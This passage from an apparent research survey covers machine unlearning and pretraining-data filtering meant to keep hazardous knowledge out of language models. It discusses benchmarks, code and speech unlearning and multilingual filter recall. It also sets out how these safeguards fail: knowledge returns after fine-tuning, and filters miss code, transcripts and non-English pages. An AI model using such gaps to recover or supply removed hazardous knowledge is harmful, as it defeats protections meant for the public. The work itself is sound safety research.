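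*Alexa, can you forget me?* (Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues, 2025) introduced UnSLU-BENCH, a test of this kind for systems that interpret spoken requests. It uses four datasets in four languages and measures how well a model can unlearn the data of particular speakers. The paper compared eight unlearning methods, which differed considerably in effectiveness and in how much computation they needed. Savelli and colleagues, an overlapping group, report that effectiveness also varied between languages.

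Other researchers define success in ways that have even less to do with facts. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) tries to make Whisper, a speech recognition model, worse at transcribing one person's voice. *QR-Erase* (2026) measures whether a model can still identify a speaker. If the lecturer who explained Orlen blue asked a developer to remove her voice, a method could pass either test while the model could still state the kiln temperature, and a model that had forgotten the temperature could still recognise her voice.

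Zhe Liu (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested the removal of facts. Liu taught Qwen2.5-Omni-7B about roughly 800 invented people through spoken questions with written answers. Half of the 2,000 training questions asked for private details such as phone numbers and salaries, and the other half asked for harmless ones such as hobbies. The model then had to forget the private details and keep the rest. A speech generator read the questions aloud, using different voices for training and testing.

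After 40 passes through the training data, the model gave the correct private detail for 49.4% of the test questions. A comparison model trained only on the harmless questions managed 0.7%. The best balance came from gradient ascent, which reduced the leak to 9.7% while accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 65% to 62%. Residual access was therefore

$$\frac{9.7-0.7}{49.4-0.7} \approx 0.18,$$

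so about a fifth of the private knowledge remained. Further training brought the leak down to 1.0%, but accuracy on the harmless questions fell to 37%. The private and harmless questions concerned the same people, which probably made it hard to remove one kind of knowledge without the other.

The forgetting carried over to voices that were not in the forget set, which is encouraging, although the test questions had the same wording as the forget examples. Both the unlearning examples and the test questions were spoken, so Zhe Liu measured only transfer to new voices.

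Low leakage may again reflect suppression. *Selective Capability Unlearning in End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Singh and Kurmi, 2026) found that stopping a speech model from using a particular function did not remove the mapping behind it.

None of these speech experiments tests whether a model that unlearned a fact from typed examples still reveals it when asked aloud. That test matters most for a text-only forget set, and it would be easy to add to Zhe Liu's design because every spoken question there began as written text.

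## Code as a source of hazardous procedures

Code is already text, so a developer could add it to a forget set without needing an image encoder or speech recognition. It is still easy to leave out, because a procedure looks very different when someone writes it as a program. The hobbyist's control script for firing Orlen blue might contain these lines:

```python
ramp(to=600, per_hour=100)
ramp(to=1140, per_hour=60)   # OB max, don't overshoot
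hold(minutes=15)
```

The magazine article gives only the temperature, but the script also gives the heating rates and the holding time because the kiln can't run without them. Scripts for laboratory equipment also include details that a written method might leave to the reader's experience. A script for a pipetting robot that mixes food colourings, for example, has to give every volume, the order of the steps and the length of each pause.

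The details of a procedure can also be spread across several places. A configuration file might contain only `seg2_max: 1140`, with the program that uses it in another file. A notebook, which mixes prose, code and results, might explain a step in one place and set its values in another. A script that analyses DNA sequences can contain expert judgement without explaining it. For example, one that ranks baker's yeasts by how well they raise dough has to specify which genes count and how much each one counts.

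### Why filters misjudge code

The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built flags a document only if it contains two listed terms, and code may contain fewer because programmers shorten names. For example, a programmer would probably write the listed term "dulbecco's modified eagle medium", a common liquid for growing cells, as `dmem`. The filter could also miss a full phrase written as `replication_capacity` if it doesn't treat the underscore as a space. A classifier could miss a hazardous procedure when the program and its settings are in separate files, since each file may look harmless by itself.

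A rule designed for prose can flag harmless text in code and miss sensitive text. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wan and colleagues (2025) discuss a method that finds private details in prose by looking for words the model has trouble predicting. They argue that it would fail on code because the names programmers invent are unpredictable but harmless, while access keys often follow predictable patterns. They instead used a tool that searches for the typical forms of passwords, keys and email addresses, but hazardous procedures have no typical form to search for.

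Code often enters a corpus as a separate dataset, which may go through different checks from the text. In the part of the Apertus corpus that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed, code came from a collection called StarCoder and made up 235 billion of 8.6 trillion tokens, or about 3%. They describe the corpus's toxicity filter as a set of classifiers for nine human languages, and it is unclear how these would treat a Python file. This matters more for a model like Beam, whose training tokens were 35% code.

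A stricter filter would remove a lot of ordinary software. One search phrase for the WMDP cyber forget set was "fuzzing", which means feeding a program unusual inputs to find its faults. Defenders do this routinely, but none of the search terms for the matching retain set concerned defensive security. A classifier trained on these two sets could therefore learn to flag security software in general. In biology, the same program can compare sequences from a virus or a yeast, so the code alone may not show whether its use is hazardous.

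### What the WMDP cyber corpora show

The WMDP cyber corpora are the main exception to the bias toward prose, because they came from GitHub. Li and colleagues rated passages with a prompt covering "details or code" that would help someone carry out an attack, so a script could qualify with little prose around it. They don't report what share of the corpora is code.

The first version of their paper gives results for two models after an early form of RMU was used to unlearn biology and cybersecurity together. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after unlearning. The last two columns are MMLU subjects the models were meant to keep.

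| Model | WMDP cyber | Computer security | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 42.9 → 24.9 | 63 → 50 | 50 → 47 |
| Yi-34B | 45.8 → 29.2 | 84 → 46 | 67 → 52 |

Both models ended close to 25% on the hazardous questions, the score expected from guessing. But Yi, the larger and better model, lost 38 points in ordinary computer security and 15 in computer science. The retain data was Wikipedia text, which probably did little to protect either subject. Li and colleagues consider unlearning more useful for biology than for cybersecurity, because most cybersecurity knowledge helps defenders as well as attackers. They suggest developers could give approved security workers access to the original model.

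None of these tests required a model to write a program. They can't show whether including code in the forget set made any difference, or whether a model that fails the questions could still write a working attack script. A developer could test the effect of including code by unlearning twice, once with the code in the forget set and once without it.

The suppressed knowledge was also easy to restore. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on one of the two cyber corpora, and its WMDP cyber score recovered. It is unclear which corpus they used, because their text and figure caption differ. If it was the forget set, the model may have relearned the material from it. If it was the retain set, training on text about databases and operating systems was enough to restore the model's answers about hacking, and a filter could hardly remove all such text.

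### Unlearning in code models

Most research on unlearning in code models focuses on stopping them from reproducing particular code, such as copyrighted files, passwords or outdated functions. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) first tried existing methods on CodeLlama-7B. These removed about 90% of the resemblance to copyrighted files, but also more than 60% of the model's general coding ability. Some of the unlearned models refused to write code, repeated common tokens or produced programs with broken syntax.

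Their own method, PROD, gives the model something plausible to write instead. At each position in the forget code, it takes the original model's probabilities $p$ for the next token, sets the probability of the token to be forgotten to zero, and rescales the rest. It then keeps $S$, the smallest set of remaining tokens that together have at least 80% of the rescaled probability. The model trains towards

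$$p_T(w)=\frac{p(w)}{\sum_{v\in S}p(v)} \quad \text{for } w \text{ in } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose that each number is one token and that after `ramp(to=` the model gives 1140 a probability of 0.90, 1200 a probability of 0.06 and 1000 a probability of 0.03. PROD removes 1140 and trains the model to write the other two in proportion to their original probabilities, so it writes 1200 two-thirds of the time and 1000 one-third of the time. The program still runs, but the temperature is wrong.

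Jiang and colleagues tested PROD on 100 copyrighted files, 1,916 samples of insecure code and 3,449 samples involving functions from particular versions of software packages. They scored each method by the share of rival results that it beat on forgetting or coding ability without doing worse on the other. PROD scored 0.42 on copyrighted files, 0.70 on insecure code and 0.58 on outdated functions, compared with 0.15, 0.25 and 0.52 for the best rival. Coding ability suffered most when the code to be forgotten was long, which suggests that removing whole procedures may damage it.

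None of the rival methods in that comparison used retain data. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) included one that does, gradient difference. They worked with outdated functions in eight Python libraries and kept only prompts for which the model wrote the outdated function in at least one of five attempts. They used half of these prompts for unlearning and held out the rest. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, in percent.

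| | Outdated function: forget prompts | Outdated function: held-out prompts | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33.5 | 33.9 | 51.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1 | 2.0 | 42.7 |
| Gradient difference | 5.4 | 5.1 | 51.2 |
| NPO | 13.1 | 12.9 | 53.1 |
| PROD | 12.9 | 12.7 | 45.7 |

Gradient difference gave the best balance on this model and on average over the three models tested. The retain examples were the model's own completions that avoided the outdated function, so they provided alternatives to write in the same place. Forgetting carried over almost completely to the held-out prompts, but those were all in Python and the function had the same name in each. This was a much easier test than recognising a procedure with every name changed.

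Functions that the libraries had retired after the model's training data ended were considerably harder to remove, presumably because the model had seen them only as recommended practice. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) also trains the model to use the replacement function, which makes sense for software updates but has no obvious equivalent for a hazardous procedure.

Chu and colleagues tried to remove memorised secrets from code models without damaging what the models had learned from the surrounding code. They searched about 5.3 million Python files and found sensitive details in 18% of them. Two small models had memorised such details from about 7% of all the files. The team's method, CodeEraser, applies gradient ascent to the secret and ordinary training to the code around it. Another term keeps the model's behaviour on other code close to the original.

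CodeEraser lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's token prediction accuracy on the targeted material from 96% to 8%. The model then solved 62% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 61% before unlearning and 41% after gradient ascent. The researchers removed only 32 samples at a time, however. Another model's coding ability fell noticeably when they removed 256 or more, and a forget set for a whole hazardous field would be far larger. They also counted unlearning as successful once accuracy fell to the model's average on unseen code, which is a lenient standard because code includes brackets and keywords that are easy to guess. CodeGen-350M passed with 45% accuracy, but a model that had never seen a password could probably guess much less of it than that.

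Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *UNBIND*, leave the weights alone and change the model's hidden states while it runs. At one layer, a detector measures how strongly a hidden state $h$ resembles those the model produces on the forget code. If this score $a(h)$ reaches a threshold, the method changes the state to

$$\tilde h = h-\kappa\,a(h)\,v,$$

where $v$ is a direction chosen to make the forgotten code less probable and $\kappa$ sets the strength. Before the intervention, repeated attempts could extract an exact run of at least 50 tokens from 188 to 262 of 300 target programs, depending on the model and dataset. Afterwards they succeeded for at most two. The models solved at most two fewer problems on one coding test and six fewer on another. This is suppression by design, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could run it without the intervention.

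All these results concern the reproduction of particular text. Jiang and colleagues measured similarity of wording for copyrighted files because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. But the idea is what makes a procedure hazardous. If the kiln model's second most likely output after 1140 had been 2084, the same temperature in Fahrenheit, PROD could have taught it to write that instead, and the model would have forgotten the original line but kept the procedure.

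### From prose to code and between programming languages

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which a model unlearned a procedure from prose and was then asked to write it as code, or the reverse. *Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models* (2024) compares unlearning in natural language and source code, but its targets are trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, rather than procedures.

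There is also little evidence on whether forgetting transfers between programming languages. Jiang and colleagues tested insecure code in eight languages, but all eight were in the forget set. Shan and colleagues report effective forgetting in multilingual and related-code tests. To show transfer, such a test would need to use forget examples in one programming language and questions in another, and check for the procedure as well as the original wording.

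Unlearning with English text may transfer to code to some extent, since code and English share some concepts inside a model. But changing only the writing system of a Hindi question could bring back a forgotten answer, and rewriting a procedure as a program changes far more than that. A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could invent some kiln procedures, teach them to a model as Python scripts, unlearn them with English descriptions, and then ask for each procedure in English, Python and a second programming language. Comparing the results with those of a model trained only on the retain set would show how much the first model could have guessed.

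### Whether a forget set can cover a skill

A more basic objection is that hacking skill comes from general programming ability. Someone who understands how a program uses memory can find a fault in the program without having read about that fault. If a model can do the same, no list of hazardous documents contains what the developer wants to remove.

WMDP gives this objection some support. In its first version, 1,090 of the 2,225 cyber questions were about reviewing functions or low-level machine instructions, or interpreting network data. Answering these depends partly on reading code well. The near-chance scores after RMU don't show that the models lost this ability, because a model might still find the fault in a function presented as an ordinary debugging task.

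The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lets us compare knowledge with practical skill. Meta tested its coding model, CWM, and three other open-weight models on WMDP for knowledge and on Cybench for skill. Cybench has 40 security challenges that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a practice system. Meta counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

| Model | WMDP cyber (%) | Cybench challenges solved | WMDP biology (%) |
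|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 | 83.2 |
| CWM | 63.6 | 10 | 78.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 86.3 |

The model with the most cyber knowledge solved the fewest challenges, and the one with the least solved the most. This is weak evidence, since there were only four models and the gap was four challenges. But when the models attacked ten practice machines with guidance at each step, the two with higher WMDP cyber scores did better, completing about 54% of the steps on average, compared with about 41% for the other two.

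In a separate test of exploiting compiled programs, a main failing of these four models was that they could not go beyond widely documented techniques. Removing descriptions of those techniques might have made them less capable attackers. But all four are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a model that can work out a technique for itself depends less on having read about it.

A forget set can weaken a general skill such as coding. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an attempt to unlearn coding altogether, using 1,009 programs that the model had written itself. RMU cut the model's success on a set of basic programming problems from 69% to 21%, while its score on school mathematics stayed at about 74%. The forget examples came from the same collection of problems as the test, so the model may have lost less coding ability than the drop suggests. But few developers would give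 up a model's ability to program to make it worse at hacking. For cybersecurity, adding more code to the forget set may therefore remove known techniques and tools, but probably not the ability to find new ones.

The objection is much weaker for laboratory scripts. Being good at Python doesn't help a model work out that Orlen blue needs 1,140 °C, so removing the scripts that contain that temperature could make a real difference.

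It is harder to establish how much biology models learn from code. The coding models CWM and Qwen3-Coder scored 78% and 83% on WMDP biology, but coding models also train on prose, so their knowledge of the subject may not come from code. Liu, He and colleagues report that the corpus of another coding model, DeepSeek-Coder, is 13% natural language. Code repositories also contain written documentation. The two general-purpose models in Meta's comparison scored higher, at about 86%, and some of every model's score may come from clues in the answer choices. To isolate the effect of code, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with biology-related repositories and one without, and compare their scores.

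## How much missed material it takes to teach a model

Suppose a filter removes the English article about Orlen blue but misses the Russian page. The miss matters only if one page is enough to teach the model the temperature. A filter can miss a good deal without consequence if a model has to see a fact dozens of times to learn it, but hardly any filter is good enough if one clear statement will do. The direct test is to train models on corpora that contain different amounts of hazardous material, but few researchers have done anything close to this because it is expensive.

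### What the filtered models could do

O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest models in these experiments, with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model, filtered or unfiltered, trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion from a mostly English web collection and 50 billion in the annealing phase. The filtered models' lower scores were therefore not due to less training.

The stricter filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, while the looser one removed a flagged document only if the classifier also labeled it hazardous. The researchers tried each filter in each phase. The table gives accuracy in percent.

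| Main phase | Annealing | WMDP biology: each answer scored separately | WMDP biology: multiple choice | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 36.3 | 43.0 | 56.1 |
| Strict | Strict | 24.4 | 35.4 | 55.5 |
| Strict | Looser | 26.8 | 34.0 | 57.9 |
| Looser | Looser | 25.7 | 35.3 | 57.4 |
| Looser | Strict | 25.2 | 36.8 | 56.2 |

On the first WMDP test, a cloze test, all four filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,076 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 1.3 points, so the differences between the filters are too small to rank them. The looser filter let through documents that the stricter one would have removed, but the models trained on those documents did not clearly score higher.

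The multiple-choice scores are less reassuring. The filtered models still scored 34% to 37% even on questions chosen to be hard to guess from the choices alone. Filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Two explanations fit these scores. The filtered models may have used ordinary biology to rule out wrong answers. They may also have learned some facts from leftover documents well enough to recognise an answer but not to favour it without seeing the alternatives.

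O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained with a much weaker filter, which removed 0.94% of documents in the main phase. It would be the most useful of their models for this question because its corpus kept the most borderline material. Their comparison of filter combinations doesn't include a score for it, but anyone could run the test on the released model.

Leftover documents could raise a model's WMDP score without teaching it the hazardous facts, though. In another experiment, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and added the rewritten papers to the annealing data. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

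The filtered models could also use facts from the prompt that they had not learned in training. The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate 1,000 questions meant to be easy for a non-expert who had a paper's abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore use the Russian page even if its training corpus had never included it. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous topics, stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

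### Why resisting fine-tuning is not the same test

Fine-tuning the filtered models with about 300 million tokens on exactly the removed subjects did not easily restore the knowledge, so a few missed documents seem unlikely to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, while it quickly undid circuit breaking in a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models therefore did not seem to hold much suppressed knowledge that could easily return.

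But a model would see a missed document during pretraining, perhaps more than once and alongside related material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a model may learn less about a subject from fine-tuning than from pretraining on the same data. If so, a document that has little effect in fine-tuning might have more as part of the original corpus.

An average score can also hide a few well-learned facts. If a model learned the answers to ten of the 1,076 cloze questions from leftover documents and guessed on the rest, its expected score would rise by only 0.7 points. That is less than the ordinary variation from chance, but the ten facts might include a step that a procedure can't work without.

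Other experiments give very different figures for how much text restores filtered knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from a collection of educational web pages and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from English Wikipedia.

| Experiment | Parameters | Test of recovery | Relevant tokens needed |
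|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Predicts PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model | 0.10 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Predicts biology articles as well as the unfiltered model | 85 to 92 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Answers WMDP biology questions | Still resistant after 305 million |

The first two experiments measured how well a model predicts text, yet their results differ by a factor of more than 800. Differences between the comparison models probably explain much of this gap. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine mainly from web pages, so a filtered model could catch up on PubMed text partly by learning how research papers are written. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on a corpus with about 137 million tokens of biology articles, the same kind of text as the test. A filtered model needed roughly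 two-thirds that amount of biology text to match it. The figure of 0.10 million therefore doesn't mean that so little text would teach a model medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to test an addition to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had removed. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. It also became worse at medicine in general, not just on the documents used for gradient ascent. This could help with missed sources, because gradient ascent on the documents a developer has found would counteract some of what the model learns from the ones the developer missed. It is unclear whether gradient ascent on English papers would also counteract a Russian one.

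### Filtering words instead of documents

Some leftover material sits inside documents that are mostly about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested how much it helps to remove this material too. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. One filter removed whole documents, and another hid individual medical tokens and did not train the model to predict them.

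They expressed the effect as a slowdown in learning:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

The slowdown is $C/C'$, where $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model and $C'$ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering.

The large gap suggests that the medical passages that survive document filtering taught the model a lot, since hiding them would otherwise have made little difference. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a model that has rarely had to predict medical words will give them very low probabilities. But the token-filtered models also answered medical questions worse than the document-filtered one, so the difference was not confined to word prediction.

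*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an older case with a similar result, in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short French passages in English documents. However, every French sentence gives a model more practice with the language, whereas a fact such as a kiln temperature may appear only once, so scattered text might teach a broad subject but not a rare fact.

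As the models grew, both kinds of filtering became more effective relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. The filtered models still got better at medical text, but more slowly. The researchers warn that filtering could become less effective for much larger models, which might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that get through.

#### When the labels are wrong

To test the effect of labelling errors, the researchers randomly reversed some of the token classifier's decisions. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Small increases above that rate made filtering much less effective, but once the rate was high, further errors mattered less.

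Lowering the classifier's threshold made it remove more text, which compensated for some of its mistakes. Large models could still learn the wanted subjects from what remained, although they performed somewhat worse on everything. A lower threshold only helps if the classifier gives hazardous text higher scores than harmless text. If it scores Russian laboratory protocols and Russian recipes about the same, a lower threshold removes both at the same rate.

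Missing documents at random is also a poor simulation of missing a whole language. Suppose a corpus covers 100 facts in 20 documents each, and a filter misses 10% of the documents. If the misses are random, an average of two documents remain for each fact. But if ten of the facts appear only in Russian and the filter misses only the Russian documents, all 20 documents remain for each of those ten facts and none for the other 90. Recall is 90% in both cases, but in the second the model can learn the ten Russian facts as well as if there had been no filter.

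Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly less well than those trained on token labels. A larger token classifier could also become more accurate than a smaller one by training on the smaller one's imperfect labels, but a larger document classifier could not. Rough labels might therefore be enough to start with in a language that has few expert labels, though the experiments used English text.

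### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

Shilov and colleagues designed a training method for cases in which some hazardous text goes unrecognised. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject, about 3% of the units in their main experiment. Training then works differently for three groups of text:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved part.
- Text confidently labelled as harmless trains the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the model learns to work without it.
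- All other text, including any unwanted text that nobody recognised, trains the whole model normally.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The researchers hoped that unrecognised text on the subject would also mostly change these weights, because the model already uses them for that subject. They call this effect absorption, and they found evidence for it when they measured which weights such text would change.

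One study compared ordinary filtering with a new method, using children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. Spanish was the knowledge to remove, and the study deliberately left some of it unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the model became noticeably better at Spanish when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. The same misses had much less effect with the new method.

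To measure how much the model still learned from missed text, they calculated how many Spanish tokens would teach an ordinary model the same amount. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unrecognised tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{0.965}{144} \approx 0.007$$

Under this definition, filtering has a leakage of 1, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

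This experiment doesn't test the case of the Russian glaze page. It removed the Spanish language itself, not facts stated in Spanish, and at least 60% of the Spanish text had correct labels in the tests with the lowest leakage. A developer who overlooks Russian has no labelled Russian. Russian text on glazes would go to the reserved part only if the model connected it with the labelled English text. The evidence for shared middle layers makes that plausible, and researchers could test it with the same method by labelling only the English hazardous documents.

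The Wikipedia experiment used more realistic labels, since articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology. A model trained without the biology articles was as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computation. Also removing medicine, chemistry and environmental articles lowered this figure only to 4%, while the new method lowered it to 1%. The biology left in related articles therefore seems to have taught this 254-million-parameter model little, whereas token filtering brought a large gain in a model seven times its size. On general subjects, the model trained with the new method did only as well as an ordinary one trained with 5% less computation.

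Shilov and colleagues expect missed text to matter more for larger models. They cite data-poisoning research showing that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Larger models usually train on larger corpora, so a filter with the same recall misses more hazardous documents. At 98% recall, it misses 200 out of 10,000 hazardous documents, but 2,000 out of 100,000. Recall would have to reach 99.8% to leave only 200 in the larger corpus. Poisoned documents repeat one pattern by design, so the poisoning research is only a loose guide to how models learn facts from scattered sources.

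### The missing multilingual comparison

None of these four studies compared an English filter with a multilingual one. Three used mainly English corpora, and the bilingual experiment treated the second language as the material to remove. Their results can't replace that comparison, because a filter could leave far more hazardous material in a multilingual corpus than in theirs. If a third of the hazardous documents are in other languages and an English filter catches one in ten of those, the ones it misses in those languages alone make up 30% of all the hazardous documents.

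A direct test would train three otherwise identical models on the same multilingual corpus, with no filter, an English filter and a multilingual filter. Let their scores on hazardous questions be $S_0$, $S_E$ and $S_M$. The share of the removable knowledge that gets past the English filter is then

$$\frac{S_E-S_M}{S_0-S_M}$$

If the scores were 45%, 33% and 27%, the share would be $6/18$, or one third. The researchers should ask the questions in English as well as in the other languages, since a user who doesn't speak Russian could still benefit from a fact the model learned from a Russian page.

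The multilingual filter would remove more Russian text than the English filter would, which could make the model worse at Russian in general. To avoid mistaking that for successful filtering, the researchers would need to replace whatever each filter removes with harmless technical text in the same language. They could also plant invented facts in one, ten or a hundred documents, with some facts appearing only in Russian. This would show how many missed documents a model needs to learn a fact, which the average score on real questions can't show.

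Training three models of the size O'Brien and colleagues used would be expensive for a university. A cheaper way to test missed formats would be to start from their strictly filtered model, which they released as it was before annealing. Researchers could add a known number of tables, transcripts or scripts to the annealing data, which makes up only 9% of the total training data, and measure what the model learns. Testing missed languages would require a multilingual model saved at a similar stage, because this one was trained on little text outside English.

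## What wider coverage would require

To catch the Russian page about Orlen blue, the glaze table, the kiln script and the lecture transcript, a developer would have to list the languages and formats in the corpus, turn images and speech into text, and screen the result with tools that work in languages other than English. The developer would also have to gather labelled examples to train the screen, measure what it misses, and test the finished model. Tools exist for most of this work, but researchers made nearly all of them for other purposes.

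### Listing the languages and formats

A developer can start with a language identifier, but these tools are less accurate on web pages than their usual test scores suggest. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and ran eight identifiers on them. Most had an average F1 in the 60s, out of 100, on the languages they covered. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text. For many small languages, the only available training text is religious, which prepares an identifier poorly for text such as forum posts.

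*FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on Apertus's main multilingual source, describes a further problem with rare languages. Suppose 100 of 10 million pages are in a rare language, and a language identifier finds 90 of them but also gives that label to 0.01% of the other pages. Only 8% of the roughly 1,090 pages it labels would be in that language. If the language were Bavarian, a hazard filter's recall "in Bavarian" might really be its recall in German. The FineWeb2 team checked for this by asking native speakers of Gilaki, Bavarian and Moroccan Arabic to label whether 2,000 randomly chosen documents were in the language.

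Identifying a page's language also takes time. *Olmo 3* found that the English filter was the slowest of the simple filtering steps in its web pipeline, so it recommends running that filter last, on the pages that the other steps keep.

Simple rules could produce a first inventory of formats. File types identify most code, a high share of digits suggests a table, and timestamps suggest a transcript. With 20 languages and five formats (prose, code, tables, scanned pages and transcripts), the developer has 100 combinations to cover, although many will contain almost no data.

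### Turning images and speech into text

OCR and speech recognition can turn scanned pages and recordings into text for the same pipeline as web text, but the output will contain misaligned tables and garbled names. A developer could handle garbled names in transcripts by giving the speech recogniser a list of likely technical names, or by searching the transcripts for words that sound like those on the blocklist.

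Photographs are harder because they may contain no words. A vision-language model can describe them, but a description such as "a blue pot with fine cracks" helps only if the filter should target the crack pattern and the model has detected it.

Errors accumulate over the steps. If conversion preserves the hazardous detail in 90% of documents, translation preserves it in 90% of those, and the classifier catches 90% of what remains, the pipeline catches about 73%.

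### Screening with a multilingual classifier

Multilingual replacements now exist for ModernBERT, the mainly English encoder behind the Deep Ignorance classifier. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza et al., 2026) uses ModernBERT's design for a family of encoders trained on 35 languages and code, and adapts them to subjects including biomedicine. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller et al., 2025) covers more than 1,800 languages, but adds over 1,700 of them only in the last phase of training, with comparatively little text in each. A developer could fine-tune either on English examples of hazardous documents and hope that the resulting classifier also recognises such documents in other languages.

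The best evidence on whether training a classifier on some languages helps it with others comes from safety classifiers, which judge whether a chatbot's messages are harmful. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) sorted 100 languages into eight groups according to how an older encoder, XLM-R, represents them. They then trained a classifier on 13 widely used languages, one or two from each group, expecting related languages to benefit. Their main tests outside English were machine translations of English benchmarks and included 11 smaller languages. Other safety classifiers are advertised as covering 17 and 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that their multilingual data is also largely machine-translated English. Translated tests can't measure how a classifier handles a text that a Telugu speaker wrote for other Telugu speakers, with local names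 for the materials.

Results for a single classifier also vary a good deal between languages. The multilingual model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. The published counts work out to a miss rate of about 7.5% over all 17 languages tested, so a developer who saw only that figure would not know that the rate for Hindi was about three times as high.

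Most of these tests are easier than a hazard filter's actual job. A biology filter mostly has to tell hazardous virology from ordinary virology, which is harder than telling a harmful request from a recipe. Balani and Panda (2026) measured how much this difference matters in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful English requests from a language model's hidden states, then applied it to translations. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions in the easy test, but in the hard test they were worded like the harmful ones, for example "how do I kill a Python process". The scores below, for Qwen2.5-7B, are the probability that a random harmful request ranks above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.

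| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Poor translation probably explains some of the Amharic result. It doesn't explain the Telugu result, because the Vietnamese and Arabic translations scored about the same for quality, yet the classifier's performance dropped far less on them in the hard test. The classifier here was given short requests, not documents, and had no training examples in the other languages, so a proper filter might do better. But no threshold will make a classifier useful if it ranks ordinary and hazardous documents in nearly random order.

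### Screening by translation

The alternative is to translate each document into English and use the English filter. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) cites earlier work that found this competitive for distant languages and those with little training data. Translating also lets the developer keep one blocklist and one set of expert labels.

The translator must preserve details such as names and numbers, which general translation scores tend to overlook. A fluent English version of the Russian page is no use to the filter if "Orlen blue" has become "eagle blue". Skow and colleagues compared GPT-5.2-chat with NLLB-200, an open translation model that covers about 200 languages, on questions and answers in 40 languages. Another GPT model graded the translations from 1 to 5. For names and numbers, GPT-5.2-chat scored higher in every language, by an average of 1.0 points and by about 2.0 in Russian.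 The grader may favour a related model, but such a large gap suggests that a developer should not choose a translator on price alone. Skow and colleagues also warn that language models still invent content when translating into or out of languages with little training data.

Running a multilingual encoder on every document and translating only the ones it flags would take less compute than translating everything. This compromise has the same weakness as the English blocklist, because a document the encoder doesn't flag never reaches the translation stage.

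### Labelled examples, and what Apertus did without them

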